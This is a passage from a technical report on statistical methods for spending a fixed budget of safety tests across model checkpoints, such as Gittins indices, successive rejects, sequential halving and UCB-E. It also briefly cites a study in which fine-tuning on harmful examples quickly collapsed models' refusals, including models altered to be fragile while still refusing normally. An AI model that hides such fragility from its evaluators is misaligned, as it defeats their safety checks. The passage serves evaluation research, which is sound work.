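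With 100 flips left, the discount factor is 0.99 and an untested coin has an index of 0.870. A coin that has landed heads four times and then tails has an index of 0.872, so the Gittins rule flips it again. With ten flips left, two heads before the tails are enough, because that coin's index is 0.707 and an untested coin's is 0.703. The Gittins rule therefore switches to new coins less readily as the deadline approaches. That makes sense for someone who collects a reward from every flip, but in the coins problem the last flip helps only by improving the final choice.

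Look-ahead has a similar weakness. It assumes all the remaining flips go to one coin, so it does not account for the combined chance of several untested coins. There may be a good chance that at least one of them would overtake the leader, even if each has little chance on its own.

Biased-robin also divides its budget sensibly, giving more tests to safer checkpoints. On each visit, it tests a checkpoint until the first failure, which takes 1/(1−*p*) tests on average for a safety score of *p*. That is 20 tests at a score of 0.95, 10 at 0.90 and about 3 at 0.70. Suppose one of the ten checkpoints scores 0.95, one scores 0.90 and eight score 0.70. Out of 400 tests, the best would get roughly 140, the second-best 70 and each of the others 24. Round-robin would give every checkpoint 40.

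Biased-robin needs no priors, discount factor or table of indices, and the evaluator can stop at any time. These are advantages for a testing team, but the experiments favoured biased-robin by giving every coin the same prior and cost. If one checkpoint is a small revision of a well-tested predecessor, the index takes that into account through the prior, while biased-robin ignores it. Madani and colleagues knew of no guarantee on how far biased-robin's regret could be from the optimum. Kapoor proved that with enough coins there can be any number of situations in which biased-robin makes the wrong choice, but did not prove that these situations are likely.

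Very safe checkpoints cause a different problem. If the first checkpoint passes 99.9% of its tests, there is a 67% chance that it passes 400 in a row and biased-robin never tests another. With equal priors, the Gittins rule would do the same. The expected regret would be tiny because the first checkpoint is an excellent candidate, but the developer would learn nothing about the other nine.

### Why high rewards can lead to a poor choice

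Bubeck and colleagues' theorem on cumulative and simple regret explains why a rule that collects more passes can choose a worse checkpoint. Their proof relies on the possibility that the best checkpoint, with a true score of μ, fails all of its first *m* tests, which happens with probability (1−μ)^*m*. The evaluator will then usually pick another checkpoint, unless later tests correct the early impression.

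Under round-robin, *m* grows in proportion to the budget, so the probability of this mistake falls exponentially. A rule with the lowest possible cumulative regret tests a checkpoint that looks poor only in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, so the probability falls much more slowly, as a power of the budget. If the budget rises from 400 to 4,000, each checkpoint's share under round-robin rises tenfold, but the logarithm rises by only 38%.

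This disadvantage appears only when the budget is large. In the 30-coin experiment, the budget allowed an average of barely two flips per coin. Round-robin revealed little about any of the coins, and the Gittins rule did better on both reward and final choice.

### Settling on the wrong checkpoint

With a constant discount factor, the Gittins rule can stop testing the best checkpoint altogether, a problem called incomplete learning. Suppose a developer has a well-tested checkpoint with a known safety score of 0.70 and a new one with a true score of 0.95. The evaluator starts with a uniform prior for the new checkpoint, counts passes as rewards and uses a discount factor of 0.9. Testing has no deadline.

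The known checkpoint's index is 0.70. The new one starts at 0.703, so the evaluator tests it first. If it fails, its index drops to 0.500. If it passes and then fails, its index is 0.635. In both cases, the evaluator switches to the known checkpoint and never switches back, because its score is already known and more tests cannot change its index. The probability of abandoning the new checkpoint within two tests is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or almost 10%.

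The rule is still optimal for its own objective. Testing the new checkpoint more would mean fewer passes now, and with a discount factor of 0.9, most of the later benefit would hardly count. But a developer who then releases the old checkpoint has a simple regret of 0.25.

A higher discount factor makes the mistake less likely. At 0.99, the new checkpoint's index after one failure is 0.7005, just high enough to justify another test. The probability of abandoning it within three tests is about 0.7%. Some risk remains at any discount factor below 1, even with unlimited testing, whereas round-robin would eventually find the better checkpoint.

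Villar and colleagues saw the same tendency in their simulated trials of two treatments. The index rule permanently shifted patients towards one treatment once it had a certain lead, even if that lead was not statistically significant. This also distorted the estimates. The worse treatment had a true success rate of 30%, but its observed rate averaged 23%, because an option that starts badly gets few further chances to improve its record. The better treatment's average was 49.6%, close to the true 50%, because an option that starts too well keeps getting tested until its average comes down.

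A developer who uses the index should therefore expect the raw pass rates of rejected checkpoints to be too low on average. This does little harm if the developer only wants to choose a release candidate, but the rates would be misleading in a chart of how safety changed during training.

Adding some randomness can prevent the rule from settling permanently. Villar and colleagues tested a version that adds a random amount to each index, with smaller additions for treatments that have had more patients. Every treatment then keeps some chance of being next. The results fell between those of the two simpler methods:

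| Rule | Average successes among 148 patients | Trials that detected the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 59.2 | 80.9% |
| Gittins index with random additions | 65.5 | 78.5% |
| Gittins index | 70.2 | 36.4% |

The randomised version kept more than half of the extra successes and nearly all of the ability to detect the difference. It looks like a better starting point than the pure rule for a developer who wants to use the index and also compare the checkpoints afterwards.

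### No score for one checkpoint can be optimal

It might seem possible to repair the index by finding a better formula for the score. Madani and colleagues ruled this out with a small example. Suppose one test remains. Checkpoint 1 is untested, with a Beta(1, 1) posterior. Checkpoint 2 has a Beta(5, 3) posterior and a mean of 0.625. A third checkpoint, with a Beta(17, 9) posterior and a mean of 0.654, may or may not be in the pool. The expected score of the final choice depends on where the last test goes:

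| Last test | Pool of checkpoints 1 and 2 | Pool of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1 | 0.646 | 0.660 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 0.625 | 0.662 |
| Checkpoint 3 | Not in the pool | 0.654 |

With only checkpoints 1 and 2, the test should go to checkpoint 1. Testing checkpoint 2 is useless because it would remain the choice even if it failed. With all three, checkpoint 3 is the current choice, and a pass by either of the others would raise that checkpoint's mean to 0.667, putting it ahead of checkpoint 3. Checkpoint 2 is more likely to pass than checkpoint 1, so it should get the test.

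A score calculated from one checkpoint's results alone cannot produce both decisions, because it would have to rank checkpoint 1 above checkpoint 2 in the smaller pool and below it in the larger one, even though both checkpoints' results are the same in each pool. In the discounted setting, the Gittins index avoids this problem because the value of testing one checkpoint does not depend on how it compares with the current choice.

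Goel, Khanna and Null (2008), in *The Ratio Index for Budgeted Learning, with Applications*, prove the same result with an example in which the third arm has the same record as the second. Testing the second arm was pointless when the only alternative was much weaker. With an equally good third arm available, testing the second becomes useful because the evaluator can keep it if it succeeds and switch to the third if it fails.

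The loss from using a single score can be small. In the three-checkpoint example, the loss from testing the wrong checkpoint is less than 0.002. Goel and colleagues also prove that if the Gittins rule uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/*h*, where *h* is the whole budget, the expected score of the arm it chooses is always at least a fixed fraction of the best achievable. Madani's version recalculates the discount factor from the remaining flips, so the proof does not cover it directly.

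This guarantee is too weak to help much with safety tests. Goel and colleagues prove that a related score, the ratio index, achieves at least 22% of what the best possible rule achieves, and they describe the constants in their proofs as large. If the best possible rule chose checkpoints with an average safety score of 0.94, a 22% guarantee would ensure only 0.21. A developer who picked an untested checkpoint at random could expect 0.91 under a Beta(10, 1) prior. The guarantee is more useful when most options are nearly worthless, as with advertising phrases that rarely attract a buyer.

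Round-robin can also do badly in theory. Madani and colleagues proved that its regret can exceed the smallest possible regret by any factor. For example, an evaluator who already knows that most candidates are hopeless would still spend most of the budget on them.

### When adaptive testing pays

The number of tests an evaluator can save by adapting depends mainly on the gaps between the best checkpoint's true score and the others'. The error in an observed pass rate shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so the number needed to detect a gap of Δ is proportional to 1/Δ². Detecting a gap half as large therefore takes four times as many tests.

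Round-robin has to give every checkpoint as many tests as the hardest comparison requires, so the total for *K* checkpoints is proportional to *K*/(smallest gap)². This matches Bubeck and colleagues' bound, by which the probability of choosing a checkpoint with a gap of Δ is at most *e*^(−Δ²*n*/*K*) if each checkpoint gets *n*/*K* tests.

An adaptive rule can give each checkpoint only as many tests as its gap from the best checkpoint, Δ, requires. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) measures the difficulty of finding the best arm by the sum of 1/Δ² over the other arms. The best checkpoint needs about as many tests as the runner-up, so a fair comparison with round-robin adds a term for it to the sum.

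For example, suppose there are 20 checkpoints, the runner-up is 0.05 behind the best, and the other 18 are 0.30 behind. Equal shares require 20/0.05² = 8,000 units of testing. The adaptive sum is 400 for the best checkpoint, 400 for the runner-up and 18 × 11.1 = 200 for the rest, or 1,000 in total. These units show only relative effort, since the actual number of tests also depends on how reliable the choice must be. The pattern of gaps changes the saving considerably:

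| Checkpoints and gaps | Equal shares | Adaptive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, with one 0.05 behind and 18 at 0.30 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 20, with all the others 0.05 behind | 8,000 | 8,000 | 1 |
| 10, with one 0.05 behind and eight at 0.25 | 4,000 | 928 | 4.3 |
| 10, evenly spaced 0.01 apart | 100,000 | 25,398 | 3.9 |

Adapting the schedule to earlier results saves the most tests when a few strong checkpoints are hard to tell apart and the rest are plainly worse. If all the others are equally close to the best, none of them should get fewer tests, so round-robin is already the right schedule. When the checkpoints are evenly spaced, adapting still saves a reasonable proportion of the tests, but both methods need so many that neither could reliably find the best checkpoint with 400. A developer would then probably release one that is only a point or two worse.

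Converting the third row into actual tests reduces the saving from fourfold to threefold. Suppose the best checkpoint has a safety score of 0.95, the runner-up has 0.90 and the other eight have 0.70. About 150 tests each are enough to rank the top two correctly 95% of the time. Round-robin would have to give all ten checkpoints 150 tests, for a total of 1,500. An evaluator who knew the pattern of scores in advance could choose almost as reliably with 500 tests, giving 150 to each of the top two and 25 to each of the others. The saving is less than fourfold because the evaluator has to guard against a lucky run by any of the eight weak checkpoints.

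A real evaluator doesn't know the pattern and must use some tests to find it. The 2012 survey describes successive rejects, a rule that drops candidates in rounds and whose guarantee is weaker by a factor of about ln *K*. For 20 checkpoints, this factor is about 3, which would reduce an eightfold saving to less than threefold. Part of the loss may be unavoidable. According to Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, on some problems every fixed-budget rule needs a logarithmic factor more tests than one that can continue until it reaches a chosen confidence level. Their own theorem shows that, apart from such logarithmic factors, a fixed budget never makes the problem harder.

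These calculations describe what good adaptive rules can achieve, but they don't show that the Gittins index achieves it. The index should save many tests on weak checkpoints because it quickly stops testing them. It may be less effective at separating the two strongest checkpoints, which requires many tests on both. In Villar and colleagues' trials, the Gittins rule rarely assigned one of the two treatments.

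## Dropping weak candidates in rounds

Several rules for fixed budgets divide tests equally among the remaining checkpoints and drop the weakest as results come in. This is effectively round-robin testing on a shrinking pool, so the strongest checkpoints all get many tests.

### Successive rejects

Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed successive rejects, which drops one checkpoint at a time. For *K* checkpoints and *n* tests, the steps are:

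1. Calculate *L* = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*.
2. In phase *k*, test the remaining checkpoints equally until each has had (*n* − *K*)/[*L* × (*K* + 1 − *k*)] tests in total, rounded up.
3. Drop the checkpoint with the lowest pass rate, choosing at random if there is a tie.
4. Repeat for *K* − 1 phases and recommend the checkpoint that remains.

With 16 checkpoints and 1,600 tests, *L* is 2.88. The first checkpoint dropped gets 35 tests and the second gets 37. Later phases are longer, and the two finalists get 275 tests each. Round-robin would give every checkpoint 100 tests.

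The probability of choosing any checkpoint but the best is at most

[*K*(*K* − 1)/2] × exp(−(*n* − *K*)/(*L* × *H*₂))

*H*₂ measures how hard the problem is. It is the largest value, across all checkpoints, of a checkpoint's rank divided by the square of its gap, where the best checkpoint has rank 1. The best checkpoint has no gap of its own, so the calculation uses the runner-up's.

Audibert and colleagues also proved that no rule can do much better. Even an evaluator who knew all the true scores, but not which checkpoint had which, would choose the wrong one with a probability that shrinks no faster than exponentially in *n*/*H*₂. Successive rejects comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit.

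### Sequential halving with 16 checkpoints

Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, closed most of that remaining distance with sequential halving. It divides the budget equally among log₂ *K* rounds, rounded up to a whole number. In each round, the evaluator shares the tests equally among the remaining checkpoints and then drops the half with the lowest pass rates. With 16 checkpoints and 1,600 tests, there are four rounds of 400:

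| Round | Checkpoints | New tests for each | Total for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 8 | 50 | 75 |
| 3 | 4 | 100 | 175 |
| 4 | 2 | 200 | 375 |

The last column assumes that the evaluator keeps the results of earlier rounds, as in the version of the algorithm from *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015). With ten checkpoints and 400 tests, the pool shrinks from 10 to 5, then 3, then 2, and the last two get 113 tests each instead of the 40 they would get under round-robin testing.

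Suppose the best of the 16 checkpoints has a safety score of 0.95, the runner-up has 0.90 and the other fourteen have 0.70. All three methods nearly always rule out the fourteen, so the result depends on how many tests the top two get. By the normal approximation, the chances of choosing the runner-up are:

| Method | Tests for each of the top two | Chance of choosing the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
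| Round-robin | 100 | 9% |
| Successive rejects | 275 | 1.3% |
| Sequential halving | 375 | 0.5% |

The published guarantees are far weaker than this. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) quotes Karnin and colleagues' bound on the error probability of sequential halving:

3 log₂ *K* × exp(−*n*/(8 *H*₂ log₂ *K*))

In this example *H*₂ is 800, and at 1,600 tests both bounds are above 1, so they guarantee nothing. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5% would take about 18,000 tests with successive rejects and about 140,000 with sequential halving. The bounds show how the error falls as the budget grows, but they are a poor basis for setting a budget or choosing between the two rules. A simulation with plausible safety scores would be more useful for both.

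### When the best checkpoint has a bad first round

Sequential halving drops the most checkpoints in its first round, when it has the least evidence about each one. It removes half the pool after 25 tests per checkpoint, and a removed checkpoint cannot return.

Suppose the best checkpoint scores 0.95 and the other fifteen all score 0.85. The best one leaves after the first round if at least eight others finish ahead of it, with ties broken at random. On average it fails 1.25 of its 25 tests, while each of the others fails 3.75. The danger depends on how many it actually fails:

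| Failures by the best checkpoint | Probability | Chance that it then leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 64% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 9% | 16% |
| 4 | 3% | 71% |
| 5 or more | 0.7% | 98% |

Multiplying the values in each row and adding the products gives a probability of about 4% that the first round drops the best checkpoint. If the others scored 0.90 instead, a gap of 0.05, the probability would be about 18%.

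With 100 tests each and a gap of 0.10, round-robin also makes mistakes, as one of the fifteen others scores highest about 8% of the time. The later rounds of sequential halving add at most 2 percentage points to its 4% error rate, so it still does better overall. The earlier gap calculation favoured equal shares when all the rivals are equally far behind, but it compared only schedules fixed in advance. An adaptive rule can also drop rivals that have bad luck early on. A rival that happens to fail 7 of its first 25 tests is unlikely to be leading after 100, whatever its true score.

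Simulations by Audibert and colleagues support this. In one, the best arm had a success rate of 0.5 and nineteen others had 0.4, with a budget of 2,000 pulls. Successive rejects was clearly more accurate than equal allocation, as it was in all their other experiments.

Dropping the best checkpoint also matters less when its replacement is nearly as good. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) bounds the probability that sequential halving returns an arm more than a chosen distance below the best. That bound does not get worse when the top few arms are almost tied.

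The observed averages of rejected arms tend to be too low, as with the Gittins index. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) proves this for sequential halving and shows that the chosen arm's average tends to be too high, so the released checkpoint would tend to look safer than it is.

### UCB-E

Audibert and colleagues proposed a second rule, UCB-E, which never drops a checkpoint. After testing each one once, the evaluator always tests the checkpoint with the highest value of

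pass rate + √(*a*/number of tests)

and finally recommends the one with the highest pass rate. The constant *a* controls how much uncertainty counts. As *a* becomes very large, the rule turns into round-robin. If *a* grows only with the logarithm of the budget, the rule becomes essentially UCB1, a standard method for collecting reward during testing.

The best guarantee comes from setting *a* = (25/36) × (*n* − *K*)/*H*₁, where *H*₁ is the sum of 1/gap² over all the checkpoints. The error probability is then at most 2*nK* × exp(−(*n* − *K*)/(18 *H*₁)). But the evaluator doesn't know the gaps, which are needed to calculate *a*. In the example with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, *H*₁ is 1,024 and *a* should be 1.07, but if the runner-up scored 0.93 instead, *a* should be 0.21.

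If *a* is too low, the evaluator can permanently stop testing the best checkpoint. Audibert and colleagues give an example in which one arm succeeds 3/4 of the time and the others always score 1/2. With *a* = 1, if the first arm fails its first four tests, its value falls to 0 + √(1/4) = 0.5, while the others' values stay above 0.5, so the evaluator never tests it again. The probability of this is 1 in 256, however large the budget.

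An adaptive version estimates the difficulty during testing and adjusts *a* to match. It beat successive rejects in all of Audibert and colleagues' simulations, but they could not prove a guarantee for it. They suggest that successive rejects does worse because it is too rigid and keeps testing a plainly weak candidate until the phase ends.

### Sorting checkpoints against a limit

A developer who wants to know which checkpoints meet a limit should not drop the weak ones and concentrate on the leaders. APT, the sorting algorithm by Locatelli and colleagues, concentrates on checkpoints near the limit instead:

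1. Test each checkpoint once.
2. For each checkpoint, calculate √(number of tests) × (distance of its pass rate from the limit + tolerance).
3. Test the checkpoint with the lowest result, update it and repeat.
4. When the budget runs out, accept every checkpoint whose pass rate is at or above the limit.

Suppose the limit is a safety score of 0.90, the tolerance is 0.02, and three checkpoints have taken 40 tests each:

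| Passes out of 40 | Distance from the limit | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 28 | 0.20 | 1.39 |

The second checkpoint gets the next test. If its pass rate stayed at exactly 0.90, the evaluator would keep testing it until it had taken about 490 tests. Without a tolerance, its value would stay at 0, and testing it would use up the whole budget.

The probability of at least one sorting error outside the tolerance band is at most

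exp(−*n*/(16*H*) + 2 ln[(ln *n* + 1)*K*])

for pass-or-fail tests. Here *H* is the sum of 1/(distance + tolerance)² over the checkpoints. Locatelli and colleagues proved that no rule can improve on this for large budgets, apart from the constants. APT needs no estimate of *H* and the evaluator can stop at any time. In simulations with ten arms and 500 pulls, only a version of UCB-E that knew the true difficulty could outperform it. With a badly chosen constant, UCB-E did about as poorly as equal allocation.

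Those simulations used a limit of 0.5. With a limit close to 1, the evaluator may reject a good checkpoint after a single failure. If a checkpoint with a true score of 0.95 fails its first test, its pass rate is 0 and its value is 0.92. Rivals with a pass rate of 0.95 would need about 173 tests each to reach that value. With ten such checkpoints and 400 tests in total, the one that failed would probably never get a second test. Starting with ten or twenty tests of each checkpoint, instead of one, would largely prevent this.

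### Evidence from language models

Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, tested UCB-E on six tables of existing benchmark results. They compared it with three methods that do not adapt. The first picks a random model and question each time. The second, which is the closest to round-robin, asks every model the same random questions. The third picks random model-question pairs but also predicts the missing answers.

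One table covered 153 models and 805 questions from AlpacaEval. UCB-E found the best model in all 50 runs after using 8% of the full evaluation, an average of about 64 questions per model. The non-adaptive methods needed 80–90%, or 644 to 725 questions per model. Across the six tables, Zhou and colleagues report savings of 85–95% relative to a full evaluation.

The savings were smallest for the hardest table, which held scores for 205 prompts, all tested with a single model on 784 mathematics questions. Finding the best prompt reliably took more than 20% of the full evaluation, or over 157 questions per prompt. Zhou and colleagues suggest that prompts for one model are harder to separate because their scores are similar. Checkpoints of one training run are probably more like those prompts than like 153 different models, so a developer should expect savings closer to those from this table.

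They set *a* = 1 throughout because it worked best on these same tables, so the results probably overstate UCB-E's performance somewhat. They also developed a variant that uses similarities between models, and it did better on the hardest tables.

Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, studied human evaluation of machine translation. They replayed 37 past evaluation campaigns, with an average of 15 models and 570 items each. Every adaptive rule began with a warm-up of five items on every model, so that one early result could not decide a model's fate. The researchers then compared each rule's ranking with the ranking from the full data, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement:

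| Rule | Agreement when the top ranks count most | Agreement when all ranks count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 0.924 | 0.892 |
| Sequential halving | 0.937 | 0.834 |
| Successive rejects | 0.949 | 0.878 |
| Upper confidence bound | 0.943 | 0.898 |
| Sampling by rank | 0.951 | 0.885 |

The upper confidence bound rule is a relative of UCB-E. Sampling by rank tests the second-placed checkpoint half as often as the current leader, the third a third as often, and so on. With 16 checkpoints, 1,600 tests and a stable ranking, the leader would get about 455 tests and the last checkpoint about 33. Unlike sequential halving, sampling by rank never drops a checkpoint, so a strong one can recover from a bad start.

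All four adaptive rules beat equal allocation when the top ranks counted most. When all ranks counted equally, equal allocation beat both rules that drop candidates, because those rules collect little data on the models they drop early. Zouhar and colleagues prove that equal allocation is optimal for that objective if every model's scores are equally noisy. A developer who wants to track safety across a whole training run should therefore keep testing every checkpoint.

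Equal allocation also did well when the evaluators started with the easiest items and compared plain averages. Its agreement was 0.873, against 0.749 for successive rejects. Under successive rejects, leading models stayed in longer and were tested on harder items, which lowered their averages relative to models tested only on easy ones. Correcting for item difficulty raised the method's agreement to 0.912. Safety evaluators could have the same problem if they begin with simple refusal prompts and save the difficult attacks for the finalists. They can avoid it by drawing items at random.

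Human graders may introduce another bias by becoming stricter as weak models are dropped and the remaining work is mostly good. Zouhar and colleagues list choosing among model checkpoints as an intended use of their method, although all their campaigns compared translation systems.

Equal allocation is also a safe choice when there are only two candidates. Audibert and colleagues note that giving each one half the budget is optimal in that case, and successive rejects splits the budget the same way.

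### What the rules need, compared with the index

The rules that drop candidates need much less preparation than the Gittins index, and they interrupt testing far less often. For 16 checkpoints and 1,600 tests, the requirements are:

| Method | What the evaluator must choose | Times it must act on results |
|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | Nothing beyond the budget | 1 |
| Sequential halving | Nothing beyond the budget | 4 |
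| Successive rejects | Nothing beyond the budget | 15 |
| UCB-E | The constant *a* | Up to 1,600 |
| Gittins index | A prior and a discount factor | Up to 1,600 |
| GittinsEval, in batches of eight | A prior, a noise level and a price | Up to 200 |

Sequential halving is easy to run in parallel because it has few decision points. With 40-minute agentic tasks and enough computers, it takes 2 hours 40 minutes, compared with 40 minutes for round-robin and 44 days for a rule that waits for each result before choosing the next test. UCB-E and the index can also work in batches, but large batches reduce accuracy. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of their similarity-based variant, batches of 128 did much worse than batches of 32.

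Giving every candidate the same prior would not change which ones sequential halving drops. *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026), which develops a Bayesian version, points out that the survivors have all had the same number of tests, so ranking them by posterior score gives the same order as ranking them by observed average. Different priors for different candidates could change the order, but standard sequential halving, like biased-robin, does not use priors.

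Sequential halving also requires a budget set in advance. If the budget is uncertain, the evaluator can run the procedure with a small one, then double it and continue from the existing results. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* shows that this uses at most twice the budget that would have been enough. *Box Thirding* (2026) describes a related method that the evaluator can stop at any time.

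For a developer choosing one of several similar release candidates, sequential halving is easier to justify than the Gittins index because it is designed for making that final choice and requires no prior or discount factor. The index works better when new checkpoints arrive during testing. Under sequential halving, a late checkpoint would have missed the early rounds, so the evaluator would have to give it extra tests before comparing it with the survivors.

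## When checkpoints resemble one another

The index theorem requires checkpoints to be independent, and those from a single run rarely are. If a developer saves the weights every ten steps during safety training, the checkpoints from steps 40 and 50 share the same pre-training and the first 40 steps of safety training. A fault that entered before step 40 is probably in both.

Results can also be correlated because the evaluator tests the checkpoints on the same items. An item that is hard for one checkpoint tends to be hard for most of the others, so an unlucky choice of items makes them all look worse. Similar true scores let the evaluator learn about one checkpoint by testing another, while shared items make it easier to see which of two checkpoints is better.

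### How one result changes two estimates

Suppose the evaluator's beliefs about neighbouring checkpoints A and B follow normal distributions, each with a mean safety score of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The correlation between the two true scores is 0.8. The evaluator runs 40 tests on A and none on B. If *y* is A's pass rate, *v* the prior variance, τ² the variance of the measurement and ρ the correlation, the new means are

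new mean for A = 0.90 + [*v*/(*v* + τ²)] × (*y* − 0.90)

new mean for B = 0.90 + ρ × [*v*/(*v* + τ²)] × (*y* − 0.90)

B's variance also falls, from *v* to *v* × [1 − ρ²*v*/(*v* + τ²)]. Here *v* is 0.0025 and τ² is 0.90 × 0.10/40 = 0.00225, so the fraction in square brackets in the first two formulas is 0.53. If A passes only 32 of its 40 tests, the means and standard deviations become:

| Checkpoint | Before testing | After, if independent | After, with a correlation of 0.8 |
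|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 ± 0.050 | 0.847 ± 0.034 | 0.847 ± 0.034 |
| B | 0.900 ± 0.050 | 0.900 ± 0.050 | 0.858 ± 0.041 |

The 40 tests on A narrow the estimate for B as much as 18 tests on B itself would. They also change B's index, although B has not been tested. The index theorem does not cover this case, and neither does the optimality proof for GittinsEval, because Xie and colleagues assume that testing a candidate changes only that candidate's state.

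Weber's proof shows where the argument for the Gittins index fails. In the proof, the evaluator pays a fee for each test equal to the tested checkpoint's lowest index so far. The proof requires that no testing rule can profit on average at these fees, and that a checkpoint's fees never rise.

Suppose a fault enters at some point in training and stays, and any checkpoint with the fault fails every test. Each failed test counts as a reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. The evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance that the earlier of two checkpoints has the fault and a 50% chance that the later one does. Calculated separately, their Gittins indices are 0.769 for the earlier checkpoint and 0.909 for the later one.

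The evaluator pays 0.909 to test the later checkpoint and quits if it passes. If it fails, the probability that the earlier checkpoint has the fault doubles to 50%, but testing it still costs 0.769. The evaluator can now test the earlier checkpoint for less than the new belief warrants, stay with it if it fails, and otherwise return to the later one. This plan makes an average profit of 0.12. Raising the earlier checkpoint's fee to match the new belief would remove the profit, but fees are not allowed to rise.

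An evaluator can still use the updated beliefs to recalculate every index after each result. This may work well in practice, but the theorem no longer guarantees it, because the index leaves out what a test of one checkpoint would reveal about the others.

### How similar neighbours are

How much an evaluator should rely on results from neighbouring checkpoints depends on how fast safety changes during training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) report unsafe rates from an exploratory run in which they trained VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests. The rates were 18.3% at iteration 10, 21.4% at iteration 20, 19.7% at iteration 30, 17.6% at iteration 40 and 16.3% at iteration 50.

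The largest change between neighbouring checkpoints is 3.1 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about as much variation among five equally safe checkpoints if each were given 400 separate tests. With 40 tests each, the typical error in a single checkpoint's rate would be about 6 points, which is larger than the range across all five.

Borrowing results from neighboring checkpoints would help an evaluator with only 40 tests per checkpoint. If the reported rates are the true ones, averaging the rate at iteration 20 with the rates on either side gives an estimate that is 1.6 points too low, because iteration 20 was the peak. But the estimate draws on 120 tests, which reduces the typical error from 6.5 points to 4.0, including the bias. Using iteration 20's results alone would be more accurate only with more than about 450 tests per checkpoint.

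Averaging is less useful for choosing a release candidate, because it also shrinks the differences the developer is looking for. It can also produce very inaccurate estimates when neighboring checkpoints come from different training stages. Latif and colleagues also tested checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released the weights from each stage. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the unsafe rate was 39.0% for the base model and 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. It then rose during preference training and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. An evaluator who averaged the base model with the next checkpoint would get a useless estimate for both. The final checkpoint was less safe than the fine-tuned one, and on a second benchmark its unsafe rate was about twice as high (9.8% against 4.8%).

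Small differences between neighbouring checkpoints may be measurement noise. When Latif and colleagues evaluated the same tuned checkpoints twice with the same recorded settings, the ranking changed. One checkpoint's unsafe rate was 3.0 points above the original model's in one evaluation and 5.5 points below it in the other.

*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) contains another example of a change that could easily be noise. Lee and colleagues trained a model that controls a simulated household robot, and measured the share of tasks it completed without causing a hazard or leaving one behind. In one training run, this share was 0.188 at step 50, 0.156 at step 70 and 0.250 at step 90. They describe this as a dip in safety, but they tested only 32 tasks, so the three rates correspond to 6, 5 and 8 tasks, and the dip is a difference of one task. An evaluator who knew that the checkpoints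 were neighbours would give it little weight.

Other changes in the same experiments are too large to dismiss. A version trained only to imitate safe actions completed 19 of the 32 tasks at step 30 but only 3 at step 60. Borrowing results from step 30 would have made the step-60 checkpoint look far more capable than it was.

Safety can collapse even faster if the training data is harmful. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small open models on harmful instructions and answers, using four examples per step, and checked them every five steps on the same 60 harmful requests. The ordinary versions complied with at least 80% of the requests after 10 to 25 steps (40 to 100 examples). Versions that the researchers had altered to be fragile, while still refusing normally, reached 80% by the first check, after 20 examples.

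This was a deliberate attack, and ordinary safety training should not produce such a collapse. But it shows that checkpoints only a few steps apart can behave differently. Suppose A passes 38 of 40 tests in the earlier example, while B, saved a few steps later, has a true score of 0.20. Anyone looking at B's results would notice the problem after ten tests, but under the correlated model, B's estimated score would fall below 0.5 only after about 76. It would take about 48 if the evaluator treated the checkpoints as independent but started with the same prior for B.

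An evaluator can build this caution into the model by allowing for a sudden change between checkpoints. Suppose there is a 5% chance that B is unrelated to A, in which case every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If B fails its first three tests, that chance rises to about 94%, and the evaluator effectively stops using A's results to estimate B's score.

### Testing checkpoints on the same items

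The other kind of similarity, from shared items, is more reliable because the evaluator controls it. If each test result has variance σ² and the results of two checkpoints on the same item have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference between their pass rates after *n* items is

2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*

When two checkpoints are tested on different items, ρ is 0 and the variance of the difference between their mean scores is 2σ²/*n*. When they are tested on the same items and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 0.4σ²/*n*, a fifth as much. Forty shared items therefore separate two checkpoints as well as 200 different items for each.

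If two checkpoints each pass 90% of tests and their results have a correlation of 0.8, they disagree on 3.6% of tests, compared with 18% if their results were unrelated. The correlation between pass-or-fail results can be this high only if the checkpoints have similar pass rates. For pass rates of 95% and 90%, the maximum is 0.69, which occurs when the better checkpoint passes every test that the worse one passes.

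A *Mitigating LLM sycophancy* experiment shows how closely results on shared items can agree.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports how often Google's Gemma 3 4B model went along with a user's view (sycophancy) at ten successive checkpoints, each tested on 100 items. The rates at the last five were 32%, 32%, 34%, 32% and 32%. Five separate samples of 100 items would typically vary by almost 5 points even if the true rates were identical. The measured rates probably varied less than that because the checkpoints answered the same questions in nearly the same way. The lowest rate in the whole run was 23%, at the second checkpoint, which the researchers kept.

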